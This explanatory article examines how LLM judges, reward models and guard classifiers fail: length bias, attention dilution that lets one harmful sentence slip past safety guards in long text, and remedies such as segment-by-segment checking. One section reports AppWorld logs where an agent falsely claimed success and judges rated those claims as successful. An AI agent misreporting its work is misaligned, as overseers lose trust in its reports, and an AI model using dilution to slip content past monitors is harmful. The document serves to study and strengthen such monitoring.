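| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa seemed to recognize correct answers well only when they were wordy. It did no better than chance on concise answers, and the correction lowered its results on wordy answers to the same level, so its apparent skill was a preference for length.

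The four newer models instead marked correct answers down for being wordy, after their developers had tried to train out the preference for length. AllenAI's model preferred the incorrect answer 44% of the time when the correct one was wordy, compared with 19% when it was concise. The correction recovered most of the accuracy lost on wordy answers for AllenAI's model and Skywork-Qwen-8B, but little of it for Skywork-Llama-8B.

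Mean accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test of reward models, fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa lost 2.2 points and AllenAI's model lost 1.9, while the two larger Skywork models lost nothing. Fein and colleagues counted a loss of under five points as acceptable. That threshold is generous, since about five points separated the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

The effect was less consistent on other kinds of text. On RewardBench2, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI's model. AllenAI's model penalized wordy maths answers even though its rewards generally rose with length. This is another case where a controlled comparison shows the opposite of a correlation across varied answers.

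The researchers also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same question, which is closer to how developers use them. On maths problems, the correction nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%. For AlpacaEval questions, the researchers derived a new direction from similar questions, and the correction improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models.

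A cruder correction can replace one fault with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as its answers got longer. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, neither of which happened when it was trained without the penalty. The researchers attribute this to the reward model also favoring confidence, which became another way to earn reward when length no longer worked. A fever answer from such a model might lose its padding but state even more confidently the false claim that 95% of fevers are gone within twelve hours.

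### Long action logs as a sign of success

Judges also grade agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. An agent's log can be long because the task required many steps or because the agent explored without achieving anything. Advani (2026) argues in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that judges confuse the two and treat a long, complex sequence of actions as evidence of success.

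Advani used logs from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for shopping, payments and music. Software checks whether the agent completed each task. The judges saw 200 failed attempts. The agent had reported success in half of them and admitted failure in the rest. The attempts in which it falsely reported success often contained many requests to read data, such as repeated checks of a payment history, but few that changed anything.

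The test measured how well a judge's ratings separated the false reports from the admitted failures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, the best of three judges, scored 0.54, and only when reminded that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37 without the reminder and 0.27 with it, so it usually rated the false reports as more successful than the admitted failures.

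But the scores near 0.5 are weaker evidence than they seem, because a perfect judge would also have scored 0.5. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and in all 200 cases it hadn't, so a perfect judge would have rejected every attempt with equal confidence. Claude's lower scores do suggest that something about the false reports looked like success, but Advani doesn't report how verdicts changed with the number of actions. In the wider set of logs, attempts with false reports weren't consistently longer than admitted failures. They averaged 23 actions compared with 37 on the easiest tasks, and 51 compared with 34 on the hardest.

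It is plausible that judges reward length itself. Researchers could test this by padding a failed attempt with harmless requests for data and checking whether the judge becomes more likely to pass it.

### What a length bonus can hide

Length bias can let the aspirin answer win a comparison even if the judge notices the aspirin. Suppose a judge would give a sound 300-word answer 7 out of 10 and the 900-word aspirin answer 6, after taking off two points for the aspirin. If the judge also adds a quarter point for every 100 words, the scores become 7.75 and 8.25, and the aspirin answer wins. The same bonus could lift the aspirin answer above a pass mark when it is scored alone.

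A preference for length can't by itself explain why a guard model labels the aspirin answer safe. The model outputs only a safe or unsafe label, so the other 600 words can't add points to offset a violation. A guard model that recognizes a violation of its policy should label the answer unsafe at any length. If it labels the answer safe, the more likely causes are a gap in the policy, missing medical knowledge, a halo effect, or the difficulty of detecting one sentence in a long text. The friendly closing line in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 2025 study also had little effect on safety comparisons, though one line is much shorter than 600 words.

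Judges that penalize length carry the opposite risk. A reward model like AllenAI's might prefer a short answer that recommends aspirin to a long, careful one that recommends paracetamol. Cutting the padding from the aspirin answer would then make it more likely to win.

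## Why is one harmful passage harder to detect in a longer text?

Adding harmless text to an answer can cause a guard model to miss a violation that it would otherwise catch. This effect, called dilution, is well documented, though mostly in texts far longer than a typical chatbot answer. The usual explanation involves attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a text.

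### How attention divides up a text

A language model splits a text into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers. A guard model computes its label from the last token's list, so attention heads have to carry information about the aspirin there from the middle of the answer. A model typically has hundreds of these heads, arranged in layers, and each one calculates a weighted average of information from the tokens so far.

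To set the weights, a head first computes a score, s, for each token. The score measures how well the token matches whatever that head has learned to pick out. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares:

attention to token i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

Here n is the number of tokens, and exp(s) is e (about 2.718) to the power of s. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention. The shares always add up to 100%, so adding a token reduces the others' shares.

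Suppose 20 tokens contain a violation, and a head scores each of them 4 points above every other token. Since exp(4) is about 55, each violating token gets 55 times as much attention as a harmless one. Their combined share still shrinks as the text grows:

| Tokens in the text | Attention to the 20 violating tokens | Score gap that would keep their share at 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 83% | 4.0 |
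| 1,200 (roughly the fever answer) | 48% | 5.6 |
| 8,000 | 12% | 7.5 |
| 32,000 | 3% | 8.9 |

In a 32,000-token text with a 20-token violation, the 31,980 harmless tokens together draw more attention than the violation, even though it stands out from each of them as much as it would in a short text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that if the gap between the relevant token's attention score and the others' stays fixed, attention to the relevant token falls towards zero as the text grows. To prevent this, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

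Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every token's share of a standard model's attention becomes tiny in a long enough text, because the model's attention scores stay within a fixed range. They also trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention focused on the right item in sets of that size but spread out as the sets got bigger.

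Real models differ from the worked example, and a text may have to be very long before attention to a violation fades. When Veličković's team ran a 4,000-token code file through Google's Gemma 2B, the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 but ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. In a head with the average spread, our 20 tokens could get at most 16% of the attention in a 32,000-token text, and only if they all had the highest score and every other token had the lowest. In a head with a spread of 14.8, they could get more than 99%. A few heads with large spreads could therefore still attend to a violation in texts too long for most other heads to do so.

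Harmless tokens also vary in score. If 20 harmless tokens in the 250-token text scored as high as the violating ones, the violation's share of attention would drop from 83% to 46% with no change in length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyzes an alternative to softmax that can give low-scoring tokens exactly zero attention, so the necessary gap in scores doesn't grow with length.

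### Fifteen guards and a lot of Wikipedia

*LongGuard*, published in August 2026, is the most direct test of dilution in safety checks. It is also the source of the ShieldGemma figures near the start. Chen and colleagues took short prompts and answers that existing benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe, and placed each one inside text from English Wikipedia. To keep this filler harmless, they discarded any piece that a panel of guards had flagged. They produced 30,400 texts at eight lengths, from about 250 to 32,000 words, and 17,600 of the texts contained an unsafe passage.

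They then ran 15 guards on these texts, counting the strict and loose settings of two Qwen models separately. Between the shortest and longest texts, recall on unsafe passages fell by 50 points on average. These are the figures for six of the guards, along with an average that gives all 15 equal weight:

| Guard | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
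| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 61% | 44% | 23% |

Text length affects some guard models much more than others. WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard are about equally good at 250 words, but at 4,000 words one catches 14% of the unsafe passages and the other 81%. A developer who tested both only on short texts could not predict this difference. Recall also doesn't always fall steadily as texts get longer. Nvidia's NemotronGuardV2 caught 17% at 4,000 words and 25% at 32,000.

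Safe recall, the share of safe texts that a guard labels safe, rose by 1.3 points on average. It rose for 11 guards and fell for the other four, which often failed to return a valid label on the longest texts. Chen and colleagues counted those failures as wrong verdicts. WildGuard failed this way 40% of the time, so some of its missed violations were counted as missed only because it returned no valid label.

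The strict setting of Qwen3Guard-Stream went from catching 85% of unsafe passages to catching 18%, but its false alarm rate also fell, from about 22% to 5%. Part of the loss may therefore come from the guard becoming more lenient towards all long text, which would lower both rates. A developer could partly undo this with a different threshold for long texts. The guard would still be much worse at telling safe text from unsafe text, because the share of unsafe passages it caught fell far more than its false alarm rate.

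### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes the unsafe passage a smaller share of the text, but it also makes the text longer. A guard might fail only because of the length, for example because its developers trained it on short texts. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made another set of texts that were just as long but consisted entirely of copies of the unsafe passage. A 32,000-word text would contain about 320 copies of a 100-word passage.

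| | 250 words | 32,000 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage in harmless filler | 76% | 25% | −51 points |
| Unsafe passage repeated to fill the text | 85% | 68% | −18 points |

(These averages are slightly higher than the plain averages across the 15 guards.)

Recall fell in both sets, so length alone seems to lower it somewhat, but the drop was nearly three times as large with harmless filler. The paper attributes most of the loss to dilution, and that's probably right.

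The split between 18 points for length and the remaining 33 for dilution is approximate, though. Repeated text is unusual, so a guard might handle 32,000 words of it worse than 32,000 words of varied unsafe text, in which case the control overstates the effect of length. But 320 copies also give the guard 320 chances to notice the problem, which could hide some of the effect of length.

The guards also detected unsafe passages more often when the passages made up a larger share of the text. They caught 84% of unsafe answers that made up more than half of the text, but only 34% of those that made up less than 0.5%. For unsafe prompts, the figures were 74% and 32%. But the smallest shares occur only in very long texts, so this comparison can't separate the effect of share from the effect of length, while the comparison using repeated copies can.

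### From attention to output score to verdict

Chen and colleagues then examined the internals of six of the guards to test whether dilution first reduces attention to the unsafe passage, then lowers the guard's output score for "unsafe" relative to "safe", and finally changes the verdict.

For the first step, they measured the last token's attention to the unsafe passage, averaged over all heads and layers. As the text grew from 250 to 32,000 words, this attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Attention in real guards evidently falls much less than in the worked example, where a single head with a fixed 4-point gap lost a factor of 25 over a similar increase in length. When the text consisted of repeated copies, attention to the unsafe material rose slightly with length.

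The second step concerns the two scores that decide the label. The margin is a guard's "unsafe" score minus its "safe" score, so scores of 3 and 1 give a margin of +2. The guard labels the text unsafe if the margin is above zero and safe if it is below. As texts grew longer with harmless filler, the margins of all six guards shifted towards safe, and several crossed zero. When the added text was repeated copies instead, the margins did not shift consistently.

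Attention, margin and recall all fell as texts got longer, but length could have lowered each of them separately, without one causing another. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for length across the 48 combinations of guard and length, the correlation was still 0.65 between attention and margin, and 0.83 between margin and recall. The correlation between margin and recall is unsurprising, because the margin determines the label. The correlation between attention and margin is more informative, but much of the variation that remains after the adjustment is between guards. It may mostly show that guards that attend more to unsafe passages also have larger margins, which could be true for other reasons, such as better training. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence as consistent with a causal chain from attention to margin to recall, but not as strict proof of it.

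Changing something inside the guard is a better test of cause. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage and the guard's standard instructions in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words, recall rose from 48% to 70%. Recall could have risen because less text was visible, so they also showed the guards an equal amount of random filler instead of the passage, and the guards labelled only 24% of the texts unsafe.

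The guards could recognize many of these passages once the filler was hidden, so the surrounding text was suppressing detection. This doesn't establish how. Hiding the filler stops it from taking attention away from the passage, but it also removes content that might have made the whole text seem like an innocent encyclopedia article. That would be closer to a halo effect than to dilution. The 24% flag rate also complicates the result. Nothing unsafe was left to see in that condition, so some of the flags in the other conditions may not have been responses to the passage either.

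A second intervention targeted attention more precisely. In each guard, the researchers picked the 5% of heads whose attention concentrated most consistently on unsafe passages. They multiplied those heads' attention to the unsafe passage by 2, 4 or 8 and left all the text visible. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

So attention to the passage affects the verdict, and some heads matter much more than others. But dilution had reduced average attention by a factor of three to five, and even an eightfold boost in the most relevant 5% of heads recovered only 6.4 points. The boost changed only what the last token drew from the passage. That would not be enough if the tokens in between had already failed to pick up the information, or if the other 95% of heads matter too. Attention dilution is part of the mechanism,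 but these results don't show that it accounts for most of it.

(Chen and colleagues also tested two remedies, checking the text in pieces and sharpening attention in the selected heads, and both recovered some of the lost recall.)

### A stronger test from document search

A different task provides better evidence that softmax itself is the cause. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small language model to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. Its accuracy fell from 96% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens.

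The researchers examined the layer where the model selects its answer. As the collection grew, the overall size of that layer's attention output shrank by only about a third, but the correct document's share of it fell from 91% to 1%, so almost all of the output came from the wrong documents. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the correct document first for 33% of questions, though the model answered only 19% correctly.

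They then changed attention in two ways. They multiplied the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, so that gaps between scores grew with the collection, as the worked example suggests they should. They also restricted the later layers to the 256 most promising documents. With both changes, the model answered 38% of questions correctly at 5,000 documents and about 20% at 10,000.

This is closer to a causal test, because the documents stayed the same and only the attention changed. But it would be a mistake to blame dilution for all of Gemini 3 Flash's fall from 95% to 16% as the collections grew. A conventional search model, which encodes each document separately and so can't suffer from this kind of dilution, also fell from 96% to 20% on the same collections. The collections contained many documents that nearly answered a question, and adding more of those makes the task harder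 for any system.

### When extra text costs nothing

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that not all filler is harmful, contrary to what the argument so far suggests. The task was to recall one fact from a long text, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Some texts surrounded this sentence with neutral filler (random numbers, random words, or one repeated sentence). Others surrounded it with similar statements about the secret codes of other things, and sometimes with a different code for the river.

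One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, recalled the code at least 96% of the time with neutral filler, even at 32,000 tokens. With similar statements, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models in the study were right at least 97% of the time when no statement contradicted the correct one, and 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did.

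Attention was still a good guide to failure. It explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far each model's confidence in the right code dropped, while length explained at most 8%. But the relationship had a threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B could lose about half of its original attention to the sentence with almost no effect, and then it failed abruptly. (Liu measured attention without altering it, so these results are predictive rather than causal.)

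This seems to contradict *LongGuard*, where plain encyclopedia text was enough to ruin detection. The results most likely differ because Liu's question includes the river's name, so the matching sentence can score far above random numbers. A guard has to find anything unsafe, in any wording, and no single phrase in its instructions matches the aspirin sentence. The gap in scores is therefore probably much smaller, and ordinary filler can overwhelm it. This would also help explain why Peng and colleagues' best judges did so well on long research reports, where each question specified exactly which requirement to check.

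Liu's result suggests another way a judge could fail on the fever answer. If one sentence recommends paracetamol and another recommends aspirin, a judge looking for the recommended medicine will find both and may base its verdict on the safe one. However, text on the same topic doesn't always make detection harder. Chen and colleagues found that the guards' recall was 2 to 4 points higher with Wikipedia text related to the unsafe passage than with unrelated text. They suggest that related text keeps signs of risk present throughout. It may also make the guards more likely to flag any text, which would increase false alarms too.

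The evidence that length alone does harm is disputed. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment that hid all the filler from attention but kept the distance between the relevant text and the question. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens. Liu reproduced a loss of this kind on general-knowledge questions, but also found that hiding filler can do more harm than showing it. On the code-recall task at 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. Models rarely process tens of thousands of empty positions, so the gap itself may cause errors. If the gap also lowered recall when Chen and colleagues hid the filler, the 70% recall they measured is too low, and the filler did more harm than their results suggest.

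Longer text can even improve detection by systems that check an answer repeatedly while a model is writing it and raise an alarm if a risk score ever crosses a threshold. A longer answer gives the score more chances to cross that threshold, which can raise both recall and false alarms (*TRACE*, 2026).

### Share, position and implicit harm

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, used shorter texts and asked models to find the harmful sentences, not just label the whole text. They mixed harmful and harmless social media posts and comments at random, numbered them, and had the model list the numbers of the harmful ones. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences.

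In one experiment, the number of harmful sentences stayed fixed while harmless ones were added, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall and precision both fell. Precision tends to fall anyway as violations become rarer, so the better evidence of dilution is the drop in recall, which means the model missed harmful sentences it had caught in a shorter list.

They also kept the length fixed, at values from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and varied the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Recall rose with the share. A measure that gives equal weight to harmful and harmless sentences peaked when about a quarter of the text was harmful, then leveled off or fell because the models had started to flag too many harmless sentences. The models were fairly good at estimating how much of a text was harmful, even when they picked the wrong sentences. A judge may therefore correctly estimate that about 5% of a text is harmful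 without being able to locate the harmful part.

Detection also depended on position. In texts of 1,500 tokens, the models generally found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. Mistral was a partial exception and did slightly better in the middle on two of the three types of harm. Chen and colleagues instead found that their guards did best with unsafe passages at the very start or end and worst with those in between. For unsafe answers, though, the start was best at every length and the end was no better than the middle. Both studies found that detection was good at the start, but they differ about the end, and they used different tasks and models.

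A harmful passage's position matters more as the text gets longer. For unsafe answers in *LongGuard*, passages at the start or end had a detection advantage of 0.1 points at 250 words and 18 points at 16,000. The aspirin recommendation is the 23rd of 40 sentences, near the middle, where detection is harder, but its position probably makes only a small difference in a 900-word answer.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser also compared explicit harm, such as an insult, with implicit harm, which a reader has to infer. All three models were better at finding explicit harm. Even when judging offensive sentences one at a time, Qwen2.5 caught 87% of the explicit ones and 59% of the implicit ones, so dilution isn't the only reason for the difference. The aspirin sentence would presumably count as implicit. It is polite and contains no alarming words, and a judge can recognize the danger only by connecting the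 drug with the patient's age.

### The cost of judging sentences alone

Judging each sentence separately removes dilution completely, but it made these models too suspicious. The toxic comments show this most clearly:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Share of sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 28% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 47% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 29% | 37% |

Only about 108 of every 1,000 sentences were toxic. Llama would catch about 106 of them and wrongly flag nearly 270 non-toxic ones.

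Recall was lower for the long lists, but precision for the shorter ones was sometimes higher than for single sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that seeing many sentences together gives a model a better sense of how common harm is. Surrounding text can therefore hide a violation but also help the judge recognize harmless sentences. The instructions may also have contributed, because the single-sentence version required a yes or no each time, while the list version allowed the model to return nothing.

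### Does this apply to a 900-word answer?

Most chatbot answers are far shorter than 32,000 words. In the benchmarks that supplied the *LongGuard* passages, average answer length ranged from 60 to 272 words, and in two sets of longer outputs the averages were 681 and 810. At these lengths, dilution is a moderate problem on average. Mean recall across the 15 guards fell from 73% at 250 words to 61% at 1,000. The size of the drop depended heavily on the guard. PolyGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost 2 or 3 points over that range, while LlamaGuard3 lost 28.

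The violation in the fever answer may be harder to detect than the answer's length suggests, however. The unsafe passages in *LongGuard* were whole prompts and answers, often around 100 words long. The aspirin sentence has 13 words, or 1.4% of its answer. A 100-word passage would make up the same share of a text of about 7,000 words, and average recall had already fallen to 44% at 4,000 words. If share matters more than length, as the test with repeated copies suggests, one bad sentence in a 900-word answer could be as hard to catch as a bad paragraph in a 7,000-word document. This is an extrapolation. Some of the unsafe prompts in *LongGuard* came from benchmarks whose prompts average only 8 to 13 words, but the paper doesn't report results for such short passages separately.

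Another reason for caution is that the filler is unrelated to the harmful text. An aspirin recommendation in a page of fever advice is on topic, unlike a prompt about weapons in the middle of a Wikipedia article on a river. The contrast could make the weapons prompt easier to spot, or it could make it look like noise. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's random mixtures of posts are no more natural. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a more realistic design that inserts harmful elements into long, harmless documents while keeping the whole text coherent.

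Chen and colleagues also tested six of the guards with other kinds of filler. Between 250 and 32,000 words, recall fell by 35 points with source code, 33 with Chinese Wikipedia text and 41 with real chatbot conversations. Much of the loss with conversations came early, as recall fell from 69% at 250 words to 59% at 500 and 44% at 2,000. Conversations are the closest of these to ordinary chatbot output, so the effect isn't limited to encyclopedia text. Still, the harmful passage was unrelated to the conversation around it.

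All the guards were also small by current standards, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and the models in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's study had 7 or 8 billion. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that larger models may do better with texts of a few thousand words. But in tests from May 2026, even frontier models missed dangerous actions more often when the record of an AI agent's work was very long.

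Any of these guards might also pass the fever answer because its policy doesn't cover bad medical advice. If a guard flags the aspirin sentence when given only that sentence and the parent's question, a developer could test for dilution by adding the other 39 sentences a few at a time and noting when the label changes.

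## How much does checking an answer segment by segment recover?

If 39 harmless sentences can stop a judge from detecting the aspirin, an obvious remedy is to check each part of the answer separately. In the main test of this remedy, guard models recovered most of the detection they had lost on long texts, but they also flagged 29% of the harmless texts, up from 17%. That rate may be tolerable in a test where more than half of the texts are unsafe. In ordinary use, where violations are rare, it could mean dozens of false alarms for every real violation.

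### Splitting the answer

The developer splits the answer into segments, has the judge check each one, and fails the whole answer if the judge flags any of them. This is the any-violation rule again, applied to pieces of text instead of criteria. If the judge gives each segment a score for how likely it is to contain a violation, the answer gets the highest of those scores:

score(answer) = max(score(segment 1), …, score(segment n))

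Good sentences can't lower the maximum across segments, so they can't offset the aspirin sentence. Checking by segment also leaves less harmless text around that sentence, which is 1.4% of the full fever answer, about 10% of a 128-word segment, and all of a one-sentence segment.

Segments can also be too small. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that guards that check every token give unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms because they see only fragments of meaning, so it groups tokens into sentences instead. Longer segments give the judge more context and require fewer checks, but they also include more harmless text alongside any violation.

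Fixed-length segments can also cut a sentence in two. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* is a guide to software that checks answers while a model is still writing them. The software uses 200-token segments by default and repeats the last 50 tokens of each segment at the start of the next check. The aspirin sentence is about 17 tokens long, so without the repetition, a segment boundary would split it roughly 8% of the time. With the repetition, at least one check includes the whole sentence.

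The developer also has to decide how much surrounding text to show the judge. The danger of the aspirin sentence depends on the patient's age, so the judge needs at least the parent's question. Too little context can also cause false alarms, as it did when Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models judged sentences alone. At most, the developer can show the judge the entire answer and ask for a verdict on only one sentence.

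### What guard models regained

Chen and colleagues, whose *LongGuard* tests measured dilution, call their version chunked detection. They split each text into non-overlapping windows of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and labelled the text unsafe if the guard flagged any window. They measured success with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. Precision of 80% and recall of 84% give an F1 of 82%, but perfect precision with recall of 10% gives an F1 of 18%.

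Splitting the text into windows didn't help at 250 words. At 1,000 words, the average F1 of six guards rose from 74% on the whole text to 80% with windows of 64 or 128 words. At 32,000 words, it rose from 40% to between 76% and 78%, depending on window size.

Because the best window size varied with the guard and the length of the text, Chen and colleagues added a step called routing. For each guard, they made a table of the best window size for each of eight text lengths, with separate entries for prompts and answers. An entry could also be "no splitting." The guard first read the whole text, and if it flagged the text, that verdict stood. Otherwise, the system looked up the entry and, unless it was "no splitting," checked the text in pieces of that size.

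They tested this on unsafe passages they hadn't used to build the tables, and on two sets of long outputs. The long outputs came from existing tests of guard models, padded with Wikipedia text to between 1,000 and 16,000 words. The table gives F1 in percent, first for the whole text and then with routed splitting:

| Guard | *LongGuard* benchmark | Long outputs, Qwen3GuardTest | Long outputs, ReasoningShieldTest |
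|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 50.0 → 77.4 | 49.3 → 67.5 | 44.9 → 67.2 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 48.4 → 79.6 | 16.5 → 78.4 | 19.6 → 69.5 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 53.8 → 82.8 | 13.9 → 84.4 | 11.6 → 76.4 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 80.8 → 82.8 | 77.5 → 76.9 | 78.1 → 75.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 80.3 → 85.2 | 79.7 → 79.7 | 83.6 → 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 75.9 → 84.4 | 74.0 → 83.8 | 83.7 → 83.6 |
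| Average | 64.9 → 82.0 | 51.8 → 78.5 | 53.6 → 76.0 |

Guards that already handled long text well gained little or nothing. PolyGuard got slightly worse on both sets of long outputs. Qwen3Guard's results there didn't change, presumably because the recommended setting in its table was not to split answers. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the most robust of the original 15 guards, wasn't among these six, but it probably would have gained little too.

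Some of the largest gains may have little to do with dilution. NemotronGuardV3 failed to return a valid label for 36% of the 32,000-word texts in the main benchmark, and shorter windows would also reduce those failures. LlamaGuard3 gives clearer evidence of dilution, because it always returned a valid label and its F1 still rose by 27 points on the main benchmark.

Most of the improvement came from splitting. Splitting with one fixed setting for each guard raised the average F1 on the main benchmark from 64.9% to 80.4%, and routing added less than two points. Routing helped more on the ReasoningShieldTest outputs, where it raised F1 from 71.9% to 76.0%.

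Checking by segment also helped with other kinds of filler. When the surrounding text came from real chatbot conversations, F1 rose from 47% to 71%. But in all these tests the harmful passage and the text around it came from different sources, and the harmful passage was often much longer than the aspirin sentence.

### Sharpening attention instead

Chen and colleagues also tried a remedy that leaves the text whole. A head's attention to a token depends on its score, s, relative to the scores of the other tokens. Attention sharpening divides every score by a number τ (tau) between 0 and 1:

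attention to token i = exp(s_i / τ) / (exp(s_1 / τ) + … + exp(s_n / τ))

If τ is 0.5, every gap between scores doubles. In the worked example of dilution, a head scored 20 violating tokens 4 points above the rest and gave them 3% of its attention in a 32,000-token text. Doubling the gap to 8 points would raise their share to about 65%.

Sharpening a head increases its attention to whatever already receives the most, which helps only if that is the violation. Chen and colleagues therefore sharpened only the 1%, 5% or 10% of heads that had most consistently picked out unsafe passages. Sharpening 10% of heads with τ at 0.5 worked best for most text lengths.

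With routing, sharpening raised the average F1 from 64.9% to 76.4% on the main benchmark, and to 71.4% and 68.8% on the two sets of long outputs. Splitting raised F1 more but caused more false alarms. On the main benchmark, the guards flagged 29% of safe texts with splitting and 22% with sharpening.

Splitting beat sharpening only on longer texts, which the averages don't show. At 1,000 words, the best sharpening setting had an F1 of 80.4%, about the same as the best window size (79.9%), while at 32,000 words splitting led by 78% to 56%. Sharpening might therefore work just as well for an ordinary chatbot answer like the 900-word one about fever. But it requires access to the guard's internal calculations, so a developer who reaches a model only through a company's API can't use it.

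### Asking about one sentence with the whole text in view

Researchers who evaluate translations have tried asking the judge a narrower question while still giving it the context. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) asked language models to mark the errors in translations. The models received the text in short segments (103 tokens on average, original and translation combined), as whole documents (507 tokens), and in groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). The errors were the same at every length, so a consistent judge would have marked the same ones.

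The judges marked fewer errors as the texts got longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists of errors averaged about 300 tokens when it read whole documents, and the combined lists averaged about 1,000 tokens when it read the same documents in segments.

Domhan and Zhu suggest that the judges were biased against writing long replies, since 99% of ordinary chatbot replies are shorter than 516 tokens. This explanation differs from dilution and is less worrying for the fever answer, because a judge needs only a few words to report the aspirin. But a judge that stops after three or four minor complaints could still leave out the aspirin.

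Focus sentence prompting, the proposed remedy, shows the judge the whole original and translation but asks about one sentence at a time. The judge can then use the rest of the document to work out, for example, who "she" refers to. With this method, the number of errors the judge marked varied much less with the length of the text. Giving the judge five worked examples of about the right length barely helped.

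A judge can mark more errors simply by being fussier, so Domhan and Zhu also checked how often it put pairs of translation systems in the same order as human annotators did. Focus sentence prompting raised this accuracy by 12 points for Qwen2.5-14B on the longest texts. The errors that judges marked in long documents also overlapped more with those that people had marked. For two larger models, they reported running times too:

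| Judge and text | Accuracy, whole text | Accuracy, one sentence at a time | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, one document | 72.1% | 80.6% | 29 → 58 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five documents | 72.6% | 82.3% | 13 → 58 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3, one document | 82.0% | 85.0% | 63 → 151 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3, five documents | 72.6% | 86.6% | 46 → 156 minutes |

The prompt repeats the sentence in question, which gives the attention heads something specific to match. This may be why the rest of the document didn't drown out the sentence, as the filler did for guard models. Liu's models could likewise find the river's code among thousands of random numbers when the question named the river.

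Asking a judge a focused question doesn't guarantee that it will recognize an error. In the one-sentence version of *JuICE*, Claude Opus 4.7 still missed most of the errors. Many of them depended on local knowledge, which pointing to a sentence doesn't supply. The method also can't penalize a sentence that the translator left out.

### More violations caught, more false alarms

A system called HallDetect shows the trade-off clearly. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, used it to find statements in summaries that the source text didn't support. A small language model splits the summary into individual claims. A second model then compares each claim with passages of the source and calculates:

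score(claim) = strongest support in any passage − strongest contradiction in any passage

If any claim scores 0 or less, the whole summary fails.

When the second model worked alone on a set of news summaries, comparing whole summaries with whole articles, it caught 52% of the bad summaries (recall), and 83% of its flags were correct (precision). HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the bad summaries, depending on which model extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct.

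The comparison overstates what splitting the summary achieved, because HallDetect also split the source article into passages. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They also found that splitting caused some false alarms, when a claim seemed to contradict the source because a pronoun had been separated from the name it referred to.

On summaries of dialogue, HallDetect caught 82% to 95% of the errors, but its precision was only about 21% or 22%. Checking the whole summary at once was no more precise and caught only 46% of the errors.

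### The arithmetic of 40 segments

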